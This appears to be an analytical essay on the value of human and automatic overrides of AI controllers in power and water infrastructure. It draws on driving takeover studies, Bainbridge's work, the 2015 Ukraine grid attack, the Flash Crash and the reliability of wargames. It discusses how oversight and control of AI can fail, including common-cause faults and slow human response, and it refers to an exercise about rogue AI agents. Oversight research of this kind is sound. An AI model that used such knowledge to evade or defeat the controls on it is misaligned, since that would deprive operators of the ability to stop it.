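| *p* | Chance of acting in time | 0.865 | Simulator studies, and a model of how fast the damage spreads |
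| *f* | False overrides a year | 4 | Trial operation |
| *c* | Cost of each false override | $0.3 million | Records of manual operation |
| *k* | Yearly upkeep | 0 | The budget |

Without an override, failures would cost $10 million a year on average (0.2 × $50 million). The override succeeds in 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.865), which saves $7.4 million. Four false overrides cost $1.2 million, so *V* is about $6.2 million a year. Because the example sets upkeep at zero, this is also the most the utility should spend each year on training crews and testing switches.

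The value of *p* comes from a simple model in which staff take five minutes on average to act after detecting the fault, including any wait for permission. If their times follow an exponential distribution, with many quick responses and a few much slower ones, the chance that they finish within *T* minutes is 1 − e^(−*T*/5). The table shows how *V* changes with the time available.

| Time available | Chance of acting in time | Yearly value |
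|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.865 | $6.2 million |
| 5 minutes | 0.632 | $4.2 million |
| 1 minute | 0.181 | $0.35 million |
| 30 seconds | 0.095 | −$0.4 million |

When staff have 30 seconds to act, the override does more harm than good, because they almost never act in time but still switch off an AI that is working properly four times a year.

The least certain number is *λ*, because there is hardly any record of AI systems failing while in charge of a grid. Without knowing it precisely, a utility can still calculate how rare failures would have to be for the override to be worthless. With the other values unchanged, that threshold is one failure in about 31 years. An engineer who can't say whether the AI will fail every three years or every ten can therefore conclude that the override is worth having.

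A more sensitive alarm can leave the utility worse off if it also causes more false overrides. Raising detection from 0.9 to 0.95 saves another $0.41 million a year, but two extra false overrides cost $0.6 million.

The formula omits the sixth step and assumes that a successful override prevents the whole loss. If running the city by hand after a real failure costs $10 million in overtime and interrupted supply, the override saves only $40 million each time, and *V* falls to about $4.7 million.

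### When one fault disables two things

These numbers also assume that the dispatcher's display is correct. Suppose that in 40% of failures, the fault that misleads the AI also corrupts the display. A broken voltage sensor could do this if the AI and the display both rely on it. The dispatcher then sees the same wrong reading as the AI, and the chance of detection in these cases drops to 0.2. The average chance of detection is now 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and *V* falls to about $3.9 million.

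A common-cause failure costs the utility $2.3 million a year in value, even though its switch works as well as before and its staff are just as fast.

Adding equipment helps much more if the new equipment fails for different reasons. Suppose the utility installs a second display for a second dispatcher to watch. When the sensor works, the two dispatchers miss a failure only if both overlook it, so detection rises from 0.9 to 0.99. When the sensor is broken, both displays are wrong and detection stays at 0.2. The average is 0.67, and *V* rises to $4.3 million. If the second display has its own sensor, detection is 0.92 when the first sensor is broken, which raises the average to 0.96 and *V* to $6.7 million. The second display is therefore worth about $0.4 million a year without its own sensor and $2.8 million with it, before the cost of any extra false alarms.

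Common causes also make it dangerous to multiply failure rates from separate tests. A utility might find that its remote controls, telephones and backup power each fail 1% of the time and conclude that all three will fail together once in a million cases. In December 2015, attackers hit all three in a single afternoon at Ukrainian power companies. In the formula, *m* must therefore be the chance that the mechanism works during a failure that staff have detected, which a test under normal conditions doesn't measure.

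### How fast drivers take over

Driving researchers have far more data on takeovers than anyone has published for AI-run grids. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the automated car drives. A stationary vehicle appears ahead, or the car signals for the volunteer to take over, and the researchers measure the time until the volunteer brakes or steers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

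Much of this range reflects how much time the drivers had. In the slowest experiment, they had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. In studies that compared long and short deadlines, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had more time. Control room staff probably also speed up when a crisis is urgent, so the exponential model, with its fixed average of five minutes, may underestimate their chance of meeting a short deadline. But faster responses can also be worse. Several of the driving studies found that drivers under pressure braked or steered quickly but hazardously.

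Other differences between the experiments are more useful for designing a control room. Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual warning, although this comparison rests on five or fewer studies. They were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, so their averages include responses by people who had just practised, unlike a dispatcher whose AI fails for the first time in three years.

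In one analysis, a request to take over shortened the response by 0.58 seconds, about a fifth of the overall average. The *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a much larger reduction of 64.7% for takeover alerts. A faulty AI may not issue any warning, and *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* lists these silent failures among the factors that significantly influence takeover time.

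An average takeover time isn't enough to estimate *p*. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues point out that collisions depend on the slowest drivers, and that the averages leave out people who never responded. If 95 of 100 drivers took over in 2.7 seconds on average and the other five never did, the published average would be 2.7 seconds, but *p* could not exceed 0.95 however much time the drivers had.

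The figures in seconds don't transfer to a grid. A driver can see the obstacle and brake without anyone's permission or help, while a dispatcher may have to compare several readings, telephone a power station and wait for someone there to act. Even for drivers, nearly all the results come from simulators, where nobody can get hurt, so real responses could be quicker or slower. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over, so alarms should make a sound, people should have practised recently, and other tasks shouldn't occupy their hands and eyes.

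If an AI stops the pumps at a water plant and the reservoir holds six hours of supply, staff have time to drive to the pumping station. They will almost certainly act in time once they know about the fault, so the value of the override depends mainly on how reliably the alarm alerts them.

### Bainbridge's argument

In the driving experiments, people took over from automation that had been running for minutes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined what happens when it has been running for years, mainly in industrial plants. The designers of these plants considered people unreliable and had automated normal operation, but they still relied on operators to handle the problems that the designers couldn't solve.

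She argues that an operator needs three abilities to take over. The first is manual skill. Studies of process operators had shown that experienced ones move a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct themselves repeatedly. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched a screen for years may control the plant like a beginner. The operator may then be unable to tell whether the plant is swinging because of a fault or because of their own corrections. Taking over also demands more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong.

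Operators also need to know how the plant behaves in general and what state it is in when they take over. They learn how it behaves by running it, and forget if they don't use that knowledge. To learn its current state, Bainbridge notes, manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from an automatic controller within a minute can't prepare this way.

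The last ability is attention. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. If the computer decides faster and with more information than a person can, the operator can't check its decisions as they happen and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

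Bainbridge's argument implies that *λ*, *d* and *p* in the formula are connected. Suppose a better version of the AI halves the failure rate from 0.2 to 0.1 a year. Staff now practise less, so detection falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and the average response time doubles to ten minutes, which reduces *p* to 0.632. The annual cost of failures that nobody stops in time rises from $2.6 million to $2.9 million, even though the AI fails half as often. These numbers are also illustrative, and with a smaller loss of skill the cost would have fallen. But they show why Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training their operators.

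Her remedies include having operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training must also cover general problem-solving strategies. She also warns against making the automation fail artificially more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The "unplug-the-agent" drill proposed in the A-CPES framework avoids this problem if the utility announces that it is withdrawing a working AI for practice.

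*Ironies of Automation* is an argument built on earlier studies and does not measure how fast skills fade in any particular job. The driving experiments support a small part of that argument, because drivers who had taken over once were faster the next time. The experiments don't show how years without practice affect a professional's skills.

In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. This common-cause failure also made the pilots' own speed readings unreliable, just as they had to fly by hand at high altitude, which airline pilots rarely do. They put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. A single accident can't show how much the unreliable readings and the lack of practice each contributed, but it does show that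 even professionals at the controls may not be able to take over successfully when they have several minutes to do so.

Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators, who regarded automation as essential because volatile generation requires more active balancing, but raised concerns about reliability, stress and skill requirements. Some of their hesitation came from experience with too many tools and outdated systems. The survey measured attitudes, so it can't supply a value for *d* or *p*. To estimate those values, a utility would have to run a simulator study with its own dispatchers and feed them wrong commands without warning.

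### Ukraine, December 2015

The attack on Ukraine's power companies tested manual fallback on a real grid. Outside attackers with valid credentials took control of the operators' equipment. No AI was involved, but a utility with a faulty AI could be in much the same position.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reconstructs the attack of 23 December 2015 from public sources. The attackers had probably gained access through deceptive emails as early as May 2014. At about 3:30 p.m. on the day of the attack, operators at one regional company saw the cursors on their screens move and open circuit breakers. The attackers struck two other companies within about half an hour. They opened breakers at more than 50 substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power.

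The operators noticed the attack immediately, but that didn't help. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute, reports that the attackers had taken over the workstations and locked the operators out. They also overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even from a working computer. They flooded a call centre with thousands of calls and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. Any attempt to stop the attack from the control room would have failed at the fourth step, the mechanism.

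The companies took their control systems offline and sent engineers to operate the substations by hand. Power was back within six hours, and one company reported an outage of only three hours for its own substations. Idaho National Laboratory dates a full understanding of the attack to an official American report two months later. Manual fallback worked without that understanding, which strongly supports treating it as a no-regret measure.

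In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway, two of the investigators, attribute the quick restoration largely to operators who "still knew how to run things manually". This fits Bainbridge's argument, since the operators had kept the skill by using it. Lee runs Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, so he has a commercial interest in advising utilities to monitor more, but not in praising the crews.

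The companies also restored power much sooner than they restored normal operation. Two months later they were still running substations by hand, and according to Lee and Conway they went without automation for almost a year. A utility that plans for six hours of manual operation may need enough staff to sustain it for months.

Several features of the case made recovery easier than it might be after an AI failure. The engineers could close the breakers by hand, and the attackers had done little lasting damage to the grid itself. E-ISAC and SANS rate the overall effect on Ukraine's power system as low. The number of substations was also manageable. If ten crews each need an hour per substation, including travel, they can visit 50 in five hours. The same crews would need 50 hours for 500 substations, and an AI that controls a large region could easily disturb that many.

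Speed may be a bigger obstacle. Lee and Conway estimate that the 2015 attack took 20 people 45 minutes, and that software used against Ukraine a year later could do the same work in 45 seconds. In the exponential model, staff who need five minutes on average would almost always act within 45 minutes, but only 14% of the time within 45 seconds. An AI with access to the same breakers could be as fast as that software, so staff would have to plan to restore power after an outage instead of preventing it.

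### Plum Island

American utilities can rehearse such a restoration on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. Homeland Security News Wire's *On Plum Island, DOE Trains Utilities, Protection Teams to Defend the Grid* traces the programme to a 2018 project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which was concerned about the armed forces' reliance on the commercial grid. DARPA's Black Start Exercise showed the value of developing technology to restore a grid after a cyberattack. A black start means restarting a grid that has lost all power without drawing on outside power, so crews must start one generator at a time and reconnect customers gradually.

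The Department of Energy extended the programme to power companies and held the first full-scale exercise, Liberty Eclipse, in 2022. The exercise is now annual. Months beforehand, a red team of researchers and partners from utilities and abroad designs attacks based on current intelligence. Utility teams then face these attacks in an environment that, according to the exercise's director, closely mirrors their own systems. One recent exercise included four types of attack: a noisy attack by people with little skill, data theft by criminals, wanton disruption, and a stealthy intrusion by experts who had engineered its physical effects.

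This comes much closer to measuring an override than a tabletop exercise does, because a participant who decides to disconnect something has to find the switch. If the organisers timed each step, they could estimate *d*, *m* and *p* separately and see, for example, whether crews lose more time on diagnosis or on travel. Homeland Security News Wire gives no times or success rates, so outsiders can't tell how well the crews did. The participants also know that an attack is coming, so the exercise probably overstates how well they would detect one on an ordinary night.

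Liberty Eclipse concerns attackers, but the organisers could adapt it to AI-run infrastructure fairly easily. Instead of using a red team, they could let an automated controller run part of the test grid and give the controller a fault, such as an outdated map of the network. The crews would then have to find an error in a system they rely on, switch the system off and do its work themselves.

### Five seconds in May 2010

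In a financial crash, as in a fast blackout, people may be too slow to intervene. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. One firm was using an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., while the price fell rapidly, it sold about 35,000 of them, worth some $1.9 billion.

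At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, called Stop Logic, paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. It is designed to interrupt cascades of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls below a set level. Each sale can push the price down and trigger the next order, much as one overloaded line trips another. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM 2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange carried none out.

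Selling pressure eased and interest in buying increased during the pause, and prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, according to the regulators' final report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010). Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange's owner, said the index future reopened at 1,056.75 and reached 1,097 within three minutes, a rise of 3.8%.

The exchange's owner, which has an interest in crediting its own safeguard, claims that the pause let traders provide much-needed liquidity and ultimately led to the rally (CME Group, 2010). The regulators are less emphatic, but a slide by SEC and CFTC (2010) dates the rebound to the moment Stop Logic was activated. The close timing and a plausible mechanism both support the claim. However, the pause also came at the day's lowest price, and there is no way to test whether buyers would have returned without it.

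The pause also had clear limits. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, it did not stop the selling algorithm, which ran until 2:51, or prevent a second liquidity crisis in individual shares. The gap between buying and selling prices in E-Minis soon returned to normal, but FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reports that far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well that day but that five seconds could be too short if major news broke.

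No person could have diagnosed the problem and acted within those five seconds. The safeguard needed no diagnosis because it responded to the market's behaviour, whatever the cause. It also belonged to the exchange, so the firm whose algorithm was selling could not switch it off. An automatic limit on an AI dispatcher can have both properties if it runs on separate equipment and checks the effect of each command.

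Pausing is harder on a power grid than on an exchange. An exchange can stop trading for five seconds with little harm, but a grid has to balance supply and demand at every moment. A utility can pause the AI's commands and keep the last settings, but this is safe only if those settings remain suitable. If the AI was about to stop discharging a battery when it was paused, the battery would keep discharging. In a water system with several hours of storage, a five-minute pause would usually do no harm and would give an engineer time to investigate.

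### Choosing an override

Overrides differ in speed, in how independent they are of the AI's faults and in the damage they do when someone uses them wrongly.

| Override | Speed | Independence | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's veto of a command | Seconds to minutes | Low if the operator and the AI use the same data | Usually small: one good command lost |
| Automatic limit | Well under a second to a few seconds | High if it has its own sensors and power | Small each time, but the same wrong setting may act at many sites |
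| Targeted shutdown | Minutes to hours, including the time to find the suspect systems | Depends on how staff identify the suspects | Part of the service, or a missed system that carries on |
| General shutdown | Quick to order, perhaps, but slow to agree on and to reverse | High, because nobody has to identify the culprit | The whole service |

Bainbridge advises that a plant should shut down automatically in an emergency if doing so is simple and cheap. She considers a manual shutdown acceptable if the process can run unattended for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concludes that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

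An operator's veto suits slow processes and unusual situations. It also keeps the operator involved, which slows the loss of skill. It loses most of its value if the AI issues hundreds of commands an hour, because the operator will start approving them without checking them.

Automatic limits can be as simple as an independent N-1 check on every command. E-ISAC and SANS also recommend limiting each workstation to its own part of the network. If one workstation controls the eastern breakers and another the western ones, an attacker who takes over the first can black out only the east. A utility could split an AI's permissions in the same way, although two copies of the same AI could still make the same mistake at the same time.

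Limits can also be wrong. In Spain, relays with thresholds below the legal minimum helped to spread the blackout. It is also hard to decide when a machine should overrule a person. SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, discusses letting automation take control when a pilot has not acted within a well-defined time, if only to give the pilot time to recover. Its discussion raises doubts about whether designers can define such situations well or specify how long the automation should wait.

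A targeted shutdown needs preparation, because staff have to know which systems they can isolate and what depends on them. Lee and Conway suggest that a utility that detects manipulation might switch off one line or reduce one generator's output. American utilities already accept such outages when they cut power to prevent wildfires. E-ISAC and SANS describe a milder option, in which the utility stops accepting commands from equipment it no longer trusts while the rest of the network keeps running. This may be the most useful form of targeted shutdown for an AI-run grid, because customers keep their power if staff or simpler controls can take over.

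A general shutdown can be the safest choice when the service is dangerous, such as a water plant that may be overdosing a chemical. For electricity, it causes the outage that the override is meant to prevent. Even a small risk of a mistaken shutdown is expensive. If an automatic limit wrongly blocks 50 commands a year at $5,000 each, its mistakes cost $250,000 a year. If officials wrongly order a general shutdown once in ten years at $50 million, the average cost is $5 million a year.

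Utilities can combine several types of override, but the second reduces only the losses that remain after the first. In the original example, the operators' override leaves losses of $2.6 million a year. Adding an automatic limit that stops half of the remaining failures saves $1.3 million a year, before its own costs. If a common fault corrupts the operators' display in 40% of cases, the remaining losses are $4.9 million, and the same limit saves almost $2.5 million, provided it doesn't rely on the same faulty sensor as the display.

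## How well simulated crises predict real ones

Several numbers in the override formula come from simulations, including the loss per failure and the chance that staff notice a fault in time. A utility that relies on these numbers assumes that a real crisis would resemble the simulated one in those respects. Wargame designers have long disagreed about how far this assumption is justified, and a few researchers have tested it by comparing simulated decisions with real ones.

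### What wargame designers claim

Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, defines valid knowledge as knowledge that matches the real environment well enough to help solve problems there. A game can produce such knowledge by letting players see connections they would otherwise miss, such as a flaw in a plan or a shortage of supplies. But Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, holds that a game "can never be truly predictive", because thousands of small accidents outside any commander's control also affect a war. A careless game can produce "valid-looking garbage", and sponsors who have paid a lot have little reason to look for it.

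Rubel gives an example from his own college. In 2000 its annual Global War Game tested whether networked computers would let American commanders act faster than an enemy. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly. The commanders therefore got permission to strike first, and they won decisively. The official assessment then praised speed of command. Rubel, who observed the game, considers that assessment invalid because the simulated leadership was unrealistic. An exercise about an AI on the power grid would have the same flaw if the organiser playing the energy minister approved every shutdown within a minute.

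Some lessons from a simulation hold whether or not the simulated disaster resembles a real one. Rubel mentions a homeland security game in which a state agency learned that it had to formally request federal help instead of waiting for it to arrive.

Peter Perla, who wrote a standard book on wargaming, argues in his contribution to *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) that predictions are made by people rather than by games. Players find out whether an insight from a game was right only when they later act on it. Perla also warns against trusting an insight just because several games have produced it, since analysts first have to establish that the cause of the agreement also exists in the real world.

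*Professional Wargaming* (Curry, 2020) reports large errors in declassified wargames. Four sets of army wargame rules from 1976 to 1980 give the chance that a Soviet T-62 tank hits and destroys a stationary British Chieftain at 750 metres as 6%, 50%, 69% and 96%. The rules cover different lengths of time, but this makes the gap harder to explain, because the 96% is for a single shot and the 6% is for 30 seconds of fighting.

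Omissions can matter more than wrong numbers. Before 1973 a Soviet tank division had only 250 supply vehicles, compared with about 1,500 for a division on the offensive in 1980. Curry calculates that an invasion of Western Europe at that earlier time would have run out of supplies in three days. The games he could examine from the period didn't model the shortage, although most of the period's games are still classified. A simulation of manual fallback could go wrong in the same way if it counted the crews but not the vans they drive.

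How accurate a game looks can also depend on when someone checks. In a 2003 board game about Ukraine, Russia deployed perhaps 150,000 troops and NATO sent as many. Curry criticises the game because the conflict that began in 2014 was much smaller. Two years after his article, Russia invaded with a force usually estimated at 150,000 or more. The game's figure for Russian troops now looks much more accurate, though its NATO deployment still looks wrong.

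Curry concludes that professional games are poor forecasts but valuable practice for decision-makers. But according to Perla, his colleague Ed McGrady has often argued that games come far closer than other techniques to predicting how people will act, because players have to react instead of saying how they would.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) gives a similar example from the electricity industry. New Zealand split up its state-owned generating company in 1999, and a competitor, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the new companies. The executives ignored how the players behaved because it contradicted their beliefs about the market. A manager later said that the exercise had predicted the future, "as we were to find out to our cost". Besides this anecdote, the paper reports a proper test.

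### Role-players against game theorists

Green took real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise and asked them all to choose what the parties had decided from the same list of options. Some students used only their judgement. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, could use any method. Other students acted out the conflict, and their group's decision counted as its forecast.

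In a simulation of a nurses' pay dispute, for example, two students played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. Each received a description of their own role and had to stay in character, without coaching or elaborate staging. The two sides arranged their own meetings, and if they hadn't agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts and combined the results. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

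| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Sale of appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in a steel plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
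| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in all eight conflicts. Green also found that the most common role-play result was right in seven of the eight, while the most common prediction from game theorists was right in three. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students and practitioners had expected game theorists to do best, with 50% correct, and role-players to get 40%.

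The benefit of role-play seems to come from the interaction between players. In Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, experts who relied on their judgement did little better than novices. Systematically comparing a conflict with similar past ones raised accuracy to 45% in his thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*. That is still well below the 60% that Green and Armstrong's *Role Thinking* (2011) reports for groups of novices who acted out nine conflicts. When Green gave the leading roles in the steel case to students who seemed suited to them, their groups did about as well as the others.

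Critics suggested that Green had picked conflicts that suit game theory badly. The three he added were of types that game theorists had chosen for their own forecasts. Game theorists' accuracy rose from 26% on the earlier conflicts to 39% on the new ones, where role-players' accuracy was 63%. But a single case can change an average over so few conflicts. In the 2002 study, game theorists scored 37% over six conflicts and students scored 28%. Without one case in which the opposing party was absent, the game theorists' score fell to 28% and their lead almost disappeared.

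J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, argued for leaving that case out. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), he adds that the remaining biases in the design favour game theory, so the true advantage of role-play is probably larger. He was not neutral, having supplied 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts in the first study. In an article for Knowledge at Wharton, he writes that he has never seen another forecasting method with such large improvements.

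Green is more careful about the limits. Only 21 of the 558 game theorists he first contacted took part, and there is no sign that they built formal models, so he tested what game theorists know rather than game theory itself. For most of the conflicts, the list of possible decisions was written after the outcome was known. This makes the task easier than a real forecast, because officials in a crisis don't get a short list that is certain to contain the right answer. If the eight conflicts were a random sample, seven correct answers would still be compatible with a true success rate as low as 53%, at 95% confidence.

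Even so, this is the best direct evidence that simulated decisions can match real ones, and Perla cites it in support of McGrady's claim. It covers people bargaining with one another, so a utility could reasonably use role-play to forecast whether a supplier would agree to withdraw an AI that other customers still depend on. The experiments provide no evidence on whether the AI would then stop.

### The Sigma games

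The Sigma games, the wargames most often called prophetic, explored the war in Vietnam at the Pentagon during the 1960s. Senior officials and experts played the governments and armed groups involved. Sigma II-65 ran from 26 July to 5 August 1965, while the United States was sending more troops. The American side tried to end the war quickly. The players for North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, prepared for a long conflict and concentrated on undermining the South's government and economy.

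The final report concluded that the guerrillas would not suffer enough casualties to give up as long as they could choose when to fight and could retreat across the borders. It also predicted that bombing North Vietnam would have little effect. Four earlier Sigma games had pointed to heavier American losses. The war continued for almost ten years and ended in a communist victory.

Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, cites a role-play by senior officers, apparently one of these games, as a forecast that came true. The officers found that limited bombing would fail, that unlimited bombing had some military advantages, and that not bombing would be better than either. Washington chose limited bombing, and it failed. That outcome confirms only the first of the three findings, because nobody can observe how the war would have gone without bombing.

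The game also added less than its reputation suggests. Three days before it began, the American intelligence agencies had estimated that more US troops would lead to more infiltration from the North, and that the communists would negotiate only if they were losing. To show that a game has predictive value, its organisers would have to prove that it improved on what analysts already believed. Not all the players drew the same lesson, either. When it ended, Walt Rostow, a senior State Department official who had taken part, still described air attacks on the North as a critical variable in American strategy.

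A famous success is also hard to judge without knowing about the failures. The Pentagon held four or five such games a year, or about 45 in a decade. If each had only a 5% chance of closely resembling later events, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%. People remember that game and forget the others. Five Sigma games pointed the same way, so luck is not the best explanation for their success, but the players may simply have shared the agencies' well-founded pessimism.

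People can also remember games as more accurate than they were. Curry quotes Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, as saying that after the Naval War College's games nothing in the war surprised him except the kamikaze attacks. But the college's 1936 rules and scenarios were designed for a decisive battle between large warships, fought mostly by day, with aircraft in a minor role. In the real war, aircraft dominated and many gun battles took place at night. Curry acknowledges that the rules alone don't show what players learned. He wants researchers to compare a large sample of old games with later events, which would reveal the games' failed predictions as well as their successful ones.

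### Where the errors come from

#### Detail

Suppose an exercise script has five steps: an AI dispatcher misreads a sensor, it sends a wrong command, the staff miss the error, a line overloads, and the neighbouring region loses power too. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is 0.8^5, or 33%. A sixth step that was also 80% likely would reduce it to 26%.

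Extra detail makes a story feel more likely, because each step seems to explain the next. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two countries then to break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though relations break off in every case where both events happen.

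#### Few runs

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, RAND's exercise about rogue AI agents, players worried that a second attack would follow. If a share *p* of all such groups would react this way, the chance that four independent groups all do so is *p*^4, which is about 5% when *p* is 47%. Four agreeing runs are therefore too few to conclude, with 95% confidence, that at least half of all groups would react this way. To conclude at the same confidence level that at least 95% would, RAND would need 59 runs that all agree.

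This calculation assumes that the runs were independent, but they had the same designers and mostly the same script. If together they provide only as much information as two independent runs, the lower limit falls to 22%.

Rubel describes a military organisation that collected findings from many games and mistakenly gave more weight to those that recurred. The same senior experts attended one game after another and repeated their opinions each time. Games can also produce matching results because of how they were designed. In Rubel's hypothetical example, two games end with several ships of one type sunk, which seems to reveal a weakness, but in one game the umpires sank the ships on purpose to see how the staff would handle the reports.

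#### Players

Analysts outnumbered officials 33 to 17 in Robot Insurgency. If 30% of the officials and 70% of the analysts voted for a general shutdown, it would win 56% of all 50 votes even though most officials rejected it.

Green's students predicted the decisions of generals and executives fairly well without any experience, which is a reason not to exaggerate this problem. But the conflicts he studied required little technical knowledge, whereas a player in an infrastructure exercise who doesn't know that a pump has a manual valve can't decide to use it.

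#### Assumptions

In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) criticise Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise in which former senior officials faced a smallpox attack on the United States. Its organisers assumed that each patient would infect ten others. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 if each patient infects three. The players had almost no chance of stopping the epidemic. Former senator Sam Nunn, who played the president, later told Congress of "simulated shock, stress, and horror". Perla and McGrady think that games persuade because players live through the story, which makes a wrong assumption more convincing than it would be in a written report.

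They also warn of what they call the "sanitary fantasy", in which designers leave out events that would embarrass their own side, such as equipment that doesn't work as promised. Players can't correct this if they share the designers' worldview. In an exercise about AI, a supplier that helps write the script is unlikely to propose a scenario in which it has known about the fault for months.

Sometimes a game raises the right question and its sponsors ignore it. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese navy rehearsed its plan in a wargame. As in Millennium Challenge 2002, the umpires returned a sunken ship to play. Rubel defends that ruling because a very unlikely dice roll had sunk the ship, a carrier. He considers it more serious that, when someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet while it was attacking Midway, the planners apparently passed over the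 question because their whole plan relied on surprise. They didn't order more searches. When the Japanese fleet attacked in June, American carriers were waiting, and Japan lost four carriers.

Downes-Martin and colleagues advise sponsors to play the opposing side, which gives them a reason to attack their own plan, and recommend that independent reviewers examine the game's design. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) proposes checking separately how each element of a game could fail, from its objectives and models to the audience for its results.

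#### Stakes

Rubel finds that players take more risks than they would in reality. In a game, nobody dies, no subordinate objects to a dangerous order, and nothing follows the last move, so players have no reason to hold anything back. In a simulated blackout, they may also shut systems down too readily, because no real hospital loses power.

Real danger can impair performance, so exercises may overstate how well people will do in a crisis. Curry cites historical research by David Rowland, who found that soldiers shoot about ten times worse in combat than in realistic exercises. Curry also watched soldiers train on a computer game while sitting together in one room. They passed on orders and regrouped much faster than troops who are scattered around a building, half deafened and covered in dust. Crews who rehearse a blackout in a well-lit room with working phones have the same advantage over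 crews in a real one.

### Wargames as experiments

Some researchers respond to these problems by running a game many times and changing one thing at a time. In the International Crisis War Game, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players work in small teams that advised the leaders of a fictional nuclear power in a crisis. Some teams had a secret way to attack the enemy's nuclear command by computer, some learned that their own nuclear command might be vulnerable to such an attack, and others faced both conditions or neither.

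*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) reports that players who feared for their own command system did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that were overconfident about their secret weapon and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams also tended to delegate launch authority in advance or to automate it. In AI-run infrastructure, officials who fear losing contact with a control room might similarly give its software more authority.

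Comparing versions of the same wargame makes errors less harmful. If players are bolder because nothing real is at stake, they are bolder in every version, and much of the error cancels out in the comparison. The comparison is therefore more trustworthy than the figure for any single version. It can still mislead if the error affects one version more than another, for example because a secret weapon is more tempting when nobody can die.

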